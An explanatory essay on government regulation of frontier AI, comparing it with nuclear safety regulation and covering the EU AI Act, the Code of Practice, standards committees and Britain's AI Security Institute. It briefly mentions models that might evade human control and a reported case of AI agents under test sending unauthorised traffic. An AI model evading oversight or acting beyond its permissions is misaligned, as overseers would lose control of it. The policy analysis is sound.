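# Government and regulators in AI safety: setting and enforcing standards, and what nuclear regulation can teach

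## What safety regulators do and why AI is compared with nuclear power

Governments use safety regulation to keep dangerous activities within limits. Most states regulate aircraft and medicines, many regulate nuclear power stations, and several began to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. Their AI rules mainly concern the most capable general-purpose models, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can write software, answer expert questions in biology or carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The few companies that train such models are called frontier developers. A regulator is a public body with the legal power to demand information from these companies, impose conditions on them or punish them.

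Researchers, company heads and politicians often compare AI with nuclear technology. Both promise large benefits, and both could harm many people who had no say in the matter if something went badly wrong. Unlike AI, civil nuclear power has decades of experience with licences, inspectors and accidents.

### The jobs of a safety regime

Safety regulation involves five jobs: setting standards, granting permission, checking what operators do, learning from accidents and near misses, and punishing breaches. A standard states what an operator must do, or what its product must achieve, in terms definite enough for an outsider to check. Permission usually comes as a licence, which carries continuing conditions and is legally required for the activity. Penalties range from a fine to an order to shut down. One agency can do all five jobs, or a state can divide them among several bodies and private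 auditors. The jobs depend on one another, because inspectors need a written standard to judge operators against, and regulators can punish only the breaches that someone has found.

A law, or statute, is an act of a legislature that binds everybody within its scope. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a ministry or agency writes under powers granted by a law. California's bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have used both. According to *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the bill would have barred developers from offering a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a state agency would have issued regulations from 2027 to update the definition of the models the bill covered.

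A technical standard is a specification of how to build, test or manage something. Experts usually draw it up in a standards body, and it binds nobody until a law, a licence or a contract refers to it. The term "safety standard" covers both legal and technical requirements, as long as an outsider can check conduct against them. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can change without breaking any rule, which makes it weak but is also why companies will make one quickly. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published one in October 2023, after the British government asked leading companies to set out their approach to safety for its AI Safety Summit. When Narayanan and colleagues examined the document two years later, some of its provisions no longer applied and OpenAI had disbanded one of the teams mentioned in it.

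### The case for state action

The most general argument for regulation is that a company's activities can harm outsiders. People who live downwind of a reactor share its risks even if they own no part of it. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and a company that does not bear it will usually run more risk than its neighbours would accept. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made this argument for AI early, when, by its own account, no deployed model yet appeared capable of severe harm to public safety. The paper was concerned with future models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, mount a catastrophic cyberattack or evade human control. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

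The public also knows far less than the developer. A patient cannot judge a drug from its packaging, and a person who asks a chatbot for recipes does not learn how much it would help someone who wanted to harm people with a pathogen. An AI developer may not know either. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection. They therefore wanted governments to have "visibility" into AI development through model registration, reporting duties and legal protection for whistleblowers, alongside standards and the means to enforce them. They welcomed industry self-regulation as a beginning but did not expect it to be enough.

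Frontier developers and their staff pressed the argument from competition hardest in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of these companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...", according to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back.

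In September the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) add in *Who Can Say No?* that investors have made slowing down even harder. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in multi-year commitments. Investment on that scale pays off only if development continues fast.

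Companies' claims that competition leaves them no choice deserve some skepticism, because a company that wants relief from its competitors has a reason to make them. But the employees' statement asked for tools and preparation and did not ask for a change of pace, and a firm that merely wanted an easier life would hardly need an international effort to get it. A rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for caution, and companies cannot impose such a rule on each other. A harder problem is that a national rule stops at the border, while the same pressure operates between countries. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this, so they first ask each laboratory to publish who inside it has the authority to stop a model, which a single laboratory can do next week. Their scheme later adds a contract that lets an outsider stop the model, and then a law.

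### The case against, or for waiting

Much of the case against early regulation comes from people who take the dangers seriously, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why he had earlier asked for little more than disclosure. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He adds that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might well have produced paperwork without addressing the danger.

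The experts' disagreements partly support his view. Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals for governing frontier AI, from a company, a group of campaigning organisations, a group of scholars, the California legislature and four US senators. Most gave government the main oversight role, but the five did not agree on which techniques reduce the risks. Four also assumed that government has the skilled people for technical tasks such as writing standards, which the researchers doubted because the US is short of scientists and engineers.

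Amodei also sees a risk in waiting for better evidence. He cites the Collingridge dilemma: the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He therefore favoured starting with disclosure laws, so that evidence from developers' own reports could help legislators aim stricter rules later. California, New York and Illinois passed such laws with Anthropic's support. By the time of the essay, he thought that stage was over. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could put banks and essential infrastructure at risk from cyberattack, and he now wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases.

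Rules can also go out of date as AI improves. Amodei writes that four years before his essay, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that by 2026 they were doing most of the programming at the big AI firms. A legislature can spend four years on one bill. Even the definition of a frontier model can become outdated. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators might begin with models trained using more than a certain very large amount of computing power, since computing power is easy to measure. They added that better data and algorithms can achieve the same performance with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would gradually come to cover the wrong models.

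Rules also give large firms an advantage. A safety assessment, an outside audit and a legal department cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand, but the larger company can spread the expense over far more revenue. The scholars' proposal included subsidies to offset the cost of licensing for small organisations, which suggests that they saw the problem. The usual remedy is a threshold. The tests that Amodei proposes, for example, would apply only to models above a set amount of computing power. This protects small firms while they stay small, but a newcomer that reaches the frontier faces the whole cost at once. Amodei's own position matters too, because he runs one of the companies best able to pay.

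These objections apply most strongly to detailed rules that a legislature sets in advance and cannot easily change. They apply much less to a duty to disclose, or to a regulator that can revise its own requirements, which is the kind that nuclear power came to have.

### How states govern civil nuclear power

The worst accidents at nuclear power stations follow a loss of control over the reactor core, which can release radioactive material far beyond the site and across borders. Each state regulates the stations on its own territory, and two international texts describe how it should do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency and eight co-sponsoring organisations issued the *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), a list of ten principles that heads a long series of requirements and guides. States choose whether to adopt it, except in operations that the agency assists. The Convention on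 Nuclear Safety (1994) is a binding treaty that covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants. It commits its parties to fundamental principles and leaves the detailed standards to national law.

Five imperatives run through both texts, and between them they cover most of what a safety regime does.

- The operator bears prime responsibility for safety. A licence holder may hire designers, builders and contractors, but under the IAEA principles it cannot delegate this responsibility to them, and the regulator's approval does not take it away. An operator that never obtained a licence is responsible all the same.
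- The regulator stands apart from the promoter. Article 8 of the Convention calls for "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The regulator also needs legal authority, competent staff and enough money. Where the state itself runs a plant, the branch that runs it must be distinct from the branch that regulates it.
- Permission comes first. Article 7 obliges each state to prohibit the operation of a plant without a licence, and to provide for the suspension, modification or revocation of licences afterwards.
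- The operator must demonstrate safety. Construction and start-up may begin only when the regulator is satisfied that the safety measures are adequate. The operator has to analyse normal running, the ways in which equipment and people might fail, and the consequences. It repeats the analysis as the plant ages and as knowledge improves, and continued operation depends on the result.
- Operators report events, and others learn from them. Article 19 requires licence holders to tell the regulator promptly about incidents significant to safety, and states must see that experience reaches other operators and other countries. The IAEA counts near misses and the precursors of accidents among the events to study.

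A reactor's operator must demonstrate that it is safe, which reverses the burden of proof that applies to most products. The regulator can refuse permission without first proving that the reactor is dangerous. Operators usually meet this burden through defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that no single technical, human or organisational failure can lead to harm. The layers must be independent, because otherwise one fault could disable several of them at once.

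The IAEA's principles call for the highest level of safety that an operator can reasonably achieve without unduly limiting the use of the plant, not for zero risk. Effort should be in proportion to the hazard, so a hospital's X-ray machine gets less attention than a reactor. The principles also require a judgement about whether the activity yields enough benefit to justify its risks, which product regulators seldom consider. The IAEA expects governments to make that judgement at the highest level in many cases, such as when a country decides whether to have nuclear power.

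Each country enforces nuclear safety within its own borders. The Convention itself relies on peer review, in which each party reports on its measures, the others question the report, and all meet at least every three years. The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety records that 87 of the 98 parties attended the April 2026 meeting and exchanged thousands of written questions, but 13 filed no report. One party told the others that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. The installation was Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, where Russia's presence prevents the Ukrainian authorities from "exercising effective regulatory control", according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). All five imperatives depend on the state being able to send inspectors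 into a plant.

### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

People who mention nuclear technology in discussions of AI may be thinking of nuclear weapons, which raise questions about arms races and treaties, or of nuclear power stations, which raise the question of how a state can let companies run something useful and dangerous. They do not always distinguish between the two. For example, Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared runaway progress in AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", which could refer to either.

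The fullest survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz searched two large databases of scholarly journals, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works, pairing terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" with "artificial intelligence", and checked the reference lists of the works she found. She identified 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions to make recommendations.

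Hatz sorted these works by the problem each addresses. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control, and mostly offer warnings. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Others deal with strategy and deterrence between rival states. A third group covers international institutions. The IAEA is both the favourite model in this group and a regular target, since critics doubt that anyone could monitor software as inspectors monitor uranium. The remaining works deal with domestic safety regulation, which is the newest category and, in Hatz's reading, a rather optimistic one. They use the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Aviation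 Administration as models for an AI regulator. They also borrow from nuclear liability law and incident reporting, and some propose requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

Her main conclusion is that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ a good deal. It can supply concepts. Writers on AI rivalry, for example, can take a precise vocabulary from deterrence theory, even if they use it only to describe how AI differs from the nuclear case. An analogy can also provide cautionary lessons, because it is useful to know why a nuclear institution would fail for AI. And it can widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, since serious statesmen once considered handing the most dangerous technology of their day to an international authority. Copying a rule directly, however, requires the two cases to be closely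 alike.

The conclusion is sound within limits, but Hatz's selection criteria favour it. She left out works that made no recommendations or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, and a sceptic who thinks the comparison worthless has little reason to write a paper that meets those criteria. The review also describes how scholars use the analogy but does not test whether a borrowed rule would work. Hatz reports that several of the scholars warn that nuclear history happened only once and cannot be rerun with other choices.

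AI regulation has other precedents too. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law. Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are the best comparison for the models of 2026, and proposes an agency like the aviation regulator. He reserves the comparison with nuclear materials for later systems that might threaten humanity as a whole, which he thinks could arrive relatively soon. For designing a regulator, these precedents are more alike than they seem, because aircraft and drugs, like reactors, need approval before use, and their makers have to supply the evidence.

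### Where AI differs, and what each difference threatens

A reactor stays where it was built, and an inspector can see whether it is running, whereas a trained model is a file of numbers, known as weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex facilities that fission requires with models that spread easily once somebody releases their weights. This threatens the principle that permission comes first. A regulator can stop a reactor by revoking its licence, but revoking a model's licence would not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Nuclear regulators face a smaller version of this problem with lost, stolen or abandoned radioactive objects, which the IAEA calls orphan sources. Governments must bring these under control, but they cannot be copied as models can. One response is to require permission before there is anything to copy.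 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual path on which developers would at first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, which the paper likens to the safety cases of nuclear plants, and eventually perhaps need approval before they start.

AI also serves many purposes, which makes the rule of prime responsibility harder to apply. A power reactor has one function and one licence holder, whereas a general-purpose model may be built into thousands of products that its developer has never seen, some of them in hospitals or power grids. Suppose a hospital adapts a model for triage and patients come to harm. The developer chose the training data and the safeguards, while the hospital chose the use and the degree of supervision. A law can split the duty between them, but then neither carries the undivided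 responsibility that the nuclear texts require, and each can blame the other. The range of uses also makes safety harder to demonstrate, because anyone arguing that a system is safe enough must first specify what it will be used for.

The speed of AI development makes it harder for regulators to learn from past failures. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers who wrote a report on nuclear power and AI for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, say a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop. The Convention accordingly expects reactor designers to use technologies "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis", and experience with one plant stays relevant to others of the same design for decades. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months. By the time a regulator has collected reports on one model, analysed them and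 passed on the lessons, the companies have moved to a successor that may fail in other ways. Reporting events is still worthwhile, but the lessons go out of date sooner, and whoever analyses the reports has to work faster than any nuclear body has needed to.

Nobody understands well how AI fails, and this hampers the demonstration of safety most. Reactor engineers can list the main routes to disaster and describe the damage, because the health effects of radiation are "relatively well understood", according to the IAEA. No comparable list exists for a model that develops abilities its makers did not plan. The nuclear industry also began with incomplete knowledge. Guerra and Khlaaf recount that the pioneering American study of reactor accident probabilities, in 1975, overlooked earthquakes and ageing equipment, among other causes. Imperfect methods are therefore no reason to drop the duty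 to demonstrate safety, although a regulator that accepts a weak demonstration may give the public more confidence than it should. Reporting is affected too, because people cannot report what they do not recognise. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but grasped its significance only after an audit in July.

Finally, private firms lead the development of AI, whereas the American state created its nuclear industry. For a generation the Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear technology and regulated it, until Congress passed the regulatory work to the NRC in 1975. The danger to the regulator's independence then came from inside the government, but with AI it comes mainly from the companies. They have the computers, most of the expertise and much of the information that a regulator would need. Rosenbacke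 and colleagues note that governments also depend on these companies for their own operations and in some cases for investment and taxes. A statute that separates the regulator from the ministry of industry, as the Convention calls for, does not reduce this dependence. The independence of nuclear regulators is not secure either. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity and talk of an AI arms race have already been used to justify reducing it.

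## How a legal duty becomes a testable standard

Legislatures usually state a safety duty in a few words, and someone then has to turn them into requirements an inspector can check. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, obliges the makers of the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate" certain large-scale risks. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether a company had done so. The missing detail may come from officials, a standards committee or the company itself, and whoever writes it decides much of what the duty means in practice.

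### Rules and principles

A rule requires or forbids a particular act, while a principle states a goal and leaves the means to whoever has to reach it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses driving as an example. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Drivers know in advance what the speed limit allows, and a camera can enforce it. Somebody has to judge what is "reasonable" case by case, but that duty still makes sense in fog, when driving at 70 would be reckless.

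Rules are cheaper to enforce than principles and apply to everyone in the same way. But they go out of date quickly when technology changes, and companies may be tempted to follow their wording without serving their purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits only when their software detected a test. Principles need fewer revisions and give firms a reason to find better precautions, but a firm that cannot tell what will satisfy the regulator may do too little or spend too much. Lawmakers can combine the two by stating the goal in a statute and putting the specifics in a regulation or a voluntary standard, which is easier to change than a statute.

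For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mainly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They reasoned that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices were new, and that developers were best placed to invent better ones. They thought some requirements could be rules from the start, and gave the example of a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Because developers' incentives differ from the public interest, Schuett and colleagues also wanted regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies applied the principles, and governments to build expertise urgently.

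The argument depends on an explicit assumption that a regulator that knows too little to write good rules can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. This is often true, just as an examiner can spot a bad proof without being able to find a good one. But it fails if judging the evidence takes the same biologists, computing power and access to the model as producing it did. In that case, a government that chooses principles to save on expertise will get something close to self-regulation.

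### Nuclear rules and nuclear goals

American nuclear regulation shows how specific a rule can be. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted an emergency cooling rule that limited the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius). An appendix specified the method of calculation. For instance, engineers had to add 20 per cent to the published figures for the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. In 1988, after years of experiments, the NRC let operators use a realistic calculation instead, as long as they accounted for its uncertainty.

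The NRC takes some of its detailed requirements from the boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose committees include people from manufacturers and power companies. The parts of the code that NRC regulations incorporate bind operators like any other regulation. Before a new edition is incorporated, NRC staff review it and attach conditions where it does not satisfy them. The agency also publishes regulatory guides, which describe methods that its staff will accept. An applicant may use another method but must persuade the staff that it works.

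Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies more on goals. British law requires an operator to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Many of the standard conditions in a nuclear site licence require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" for tasks such as producing safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough for a stated use. Inspectors judge the argument using ONR's published assessment principles, which do not prescribe a design. When British inspectors assessed the reactor planned for Hinkley Point, they doubted that its computerised control and protection systems were independent enough of each other. The designers added a backup that did not depend on computers, although no British rule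 specified one.

In practice the two countries differ less than this suggests. ONR expects operators to follow established good practice, including engineering codes, or to show that their alternative is as good. Its inspectors can therefore check a doubtful weld against a code. An AI inspector who doubts a company's test of whether its model deceives people has few accepted references to consult, so goal-setting is harder for an AI regulator than for ONR.

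### From Article 55 to a file of evidence

The EU has gone furthest in turning a general duty on frontier developers into detailed expectations. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company that puts such a model on the market, called the provider, must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but the article does not specify how much assessment is enough.

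Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation and published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, divided into measures. Suppose a company that has signed the Code wants to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

1. The company writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and manage systemic risks, and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
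2. It identifies the risks to examine. The Code makes four compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
3. It analyses each risk. For biological weapons it would test what the model knows and can do, work out how an attacker might use that help, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers have to try hard to draw out the model's abilities, because a real attacker would.
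4. It compares the result with acceptance criteria from its own framework. These have to include measurable tiers of risk and a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis, or holds the model back.
5. It submits a Model Report with the results and its reasons for going ahead, and keeps further records of its tests and safeguards in case the AI Office asks for them.

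The Code also requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need staff, money, information and computing power, and the company has to describe the arrangement in its framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies three methods of legal interpretation to these few provisions and ends with a detailed checklist, which turns a principle in a statute into something close to a rule.

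An inspector can now check whether the framework exists, whether a named person owns each risk, whether the company ran the tests and whether it followed its own criteria. It still takes judgement to decide whether those criteria are strict enough, because the Code sets no numerical limit on risk. Companies may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but Article 55 still binds them, and they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

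### Harmonised standards and why they are late

Since 1985, EU legislators have set only "essential requirements" for products and left the technical specifications to European standards bodies. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, a committee drafts it, and the Commission compares the result with the law. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove for itself that its product meets each requirement.

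CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, draft the standards for AI. In 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but have no vote. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, where people can comment without belonging to their national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

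The committee's standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education, employment or critical infrastructure. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025. Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of standards. Parliament and the Council instead adopted an amending law in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by other EU safety laws.

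On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The others were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. For these models, it points companies to the Code of Practice, but as the European Parliament notes, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows the Code may still have to defend its compliance.

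The delay exposes a weakness in the method. Once companies depend on a standard to know what the law requires, a slow committee can postpone the law without anyone voting to weaken it. Fixed dates limit the committee's power to delay the law. But if the committee is late again, companies will face the duties without the promised guidance, and legislators will be under the same pressure as in 2026.

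### Company frameworks, public guidance and state standards

A legislature can set a standard without a committee by holding each developer to commitments it wrote itself. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. This method is quick, and the detail comes from people who know the models. An inspector can then check whether a company followed its framework, but companies have a reason to promise little, because a more demanding framework is easier to breach. The EU Code reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

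In the United States and Britain, government institutes have mostly drafted guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, drafted guidance on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. The centre was later renamed CAISI, and in autumn 2026 it became CAISSI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, free software for testing models, in 2024. Shared software can standardise practice by itself, because laboratories that use it can run the same test in the same way and compare results.

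*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that AI safety institutes are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff, public status and the ability to bring companies and researchers together. They can also draft guidance without waiting for hundreds of delegates to agree. But their guidance is voluntary, and a new government can change their priorities.

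China assigns much of this work to TC260, a state-directed national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) are unusually easy to test. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it checks a sample of at least 1,000 by hand, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

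An official can check those percentages in a way that nobody can check "adequate" mitigation. But the state got this precision by choosing something easy to count. The percentages mainly measure what a chatbot says, and the document's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass comfortably and still give expert help with a cyberattack to someone who knew how to ask.

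### Who sits on the committee

Critics of the European system object that the industry writes the rules it will have to follow. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn profiles and other public material and found 143 people who claimed to work on JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent, while 13 came from civil society. People who advertise their committee work may not be typical of the rest, but when the group asked for comment, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants.

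A year later the European Commission gave a different picture. It cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give a response rate in its reply, and "independents" could include consultants. Outsiders cannot check the committee's makeup because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers. Even the Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform see only which national body appointed each person.

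Counting participants would not show how much influence each company has, because a multinational can join the national standards bodies of several countries where it has branches. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced the same opinion and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak, who took part in the standards work for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can shape the draft from the start.

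Part of the Commission's defence is that companies will have to use the standards and have much of the expertise, so a committee without them would write requirements that nobody could follow. The EU also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and a small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management. Above all, the committee's decisions are not final, because the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, and member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards.

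That control has had some effect. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm, so a company could manage its own uncertainties well and still leave the public exposed. But refusing a draft sends the committee back to work when the standards are already late, which gives officials a reason to accept a mediocre one.

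The secrecy is harder to defend. During an inquiry, the European Ombudsman pointed out that harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the office asked for more openness. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would let everyone else take the industry's advantage into account, though it would not remove that advantage.

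### Standards before the science is ready

Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure what the standards are supposed to control. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It is hard to design tests of dangerous abilities that meet these criteria. If a team fails to get useful instructions for a weapon out of a model, the model may lack the knowledge, or another team with better prompts and more time might succeed. A pass on such a test would therefore partly reflect the limits of the testers.

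Committees tend to respond by standardising the process. EN 18286, the only AI standard the Commission had approved by October 2026, covers how a provider manages quality, not how well its system performs. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that focusing on process can make outcomes harder to enforce. In Shrishak's example, a company takes every required step against bias in its data and complies with the law, but still produces a biased system.

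Process standards are still worth having while the science is young. Before anyone agrees on a pass mark, a standard can specify how long testers get, which tools they use, what they record and whether an outsider can repeat the work. This makes results comparable, which researchers need in order to improve the measurements. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports that NIST made a similar distinction in 2024. NIST considered shared testing practices and incident response plans ready for standards, but thought that techniques for explaining a model's behaviour needed more basic research.

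When the American cooling rule was set in 1974, engineers disagreed about how an overheating core would behave. The regulator dealt with part of the uncertainty by requiring them to assume 1.2 times the heat output that the best figures gave. Under the EU Code, which borrows this idea, a company's acceptance criteria should include a safety margin. But the nuclear engineers were working with temperature and heat, whereas there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. A company that claims a wide margin may therefore simply have chosen a scale that makes it look wide.

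Early standards for AI will need frequent correction, which is a reason to put them in documents that a regulator can change quickly. International bodies typically revise a standard every five years. The NRC did not allow realistic calculations under the American cooling rule until 1988, fourteen years after the rule was issued. That delay was tolerable because reactors still worked much as they had in 1974.

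## Which body should regulate: the institutional models

In late 2026, most governments were still deciding who should enforce standards for frontier AI. They had five main arrangements to choose from, which differ in who writes the rules, who tests the models, who pays and who can punish a developer.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who tests | Who pays | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
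| Existing regulators plus a testing institute (Britain) | Parliament and the regulators, each for its own sector | The institute, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers, and levies on some sectors | Each regulator, within its own sector |
| A dedicated agency (Australia's plan) | The legislature and the agency | The agency or outside evaluators | Taxpayers or fees from developers | The agency |
| A supranational office (the EU) | EU legislators, with a code of practice for the detail | Developers, with checks by the office | The EU budget | The European Commission |
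| An industry body under public supervision | The body, with a public regulator's approval | The body | Member companies | The body, subject to public review |
| Licensed private certifiers | Competing certifiers | The certifiers | The developers they certify | The certifier, by withdrawing its certificate |

### Existing regulators and a testing institute

In 2023 the British government decided against creating an AI regulator. It published principles and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, so that the medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with automated lending. These bodies already have inspectors and legal powers, and they know the settings in which a system can do harm. But they oversee AI only when somebody has built it into a product or service in their field. A general-purpose model does not belong to any sector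 while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally.

Later the same year, the government founded an institute, now called AISI, to learn about such models. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, whereas nuclear inspectors do not have to negotiate entry to a site. AISI's access is therefore fragile. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon when he spoke.

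In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work in *Guardrails for growth* but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if AISI found that a model's safeguards failed, the company could still release the model.

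The MPs counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and it has no statutory right to examine models or power to restrict or halt their deployment. Companies do not have to provide evidence of safety before release or report incidents, and there is no independent check on their safety claims. Whistleblowers have too little protection. Controls on how developers train models, contain them and use them internally are inadequate, and safeguards are weak for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. People harmed by AI lack good ways to get compensation.

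The committee did not expect one law to fill all these gaps. It described five approaches, all of which may be necessary:

- targeted legislation and regulation against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm
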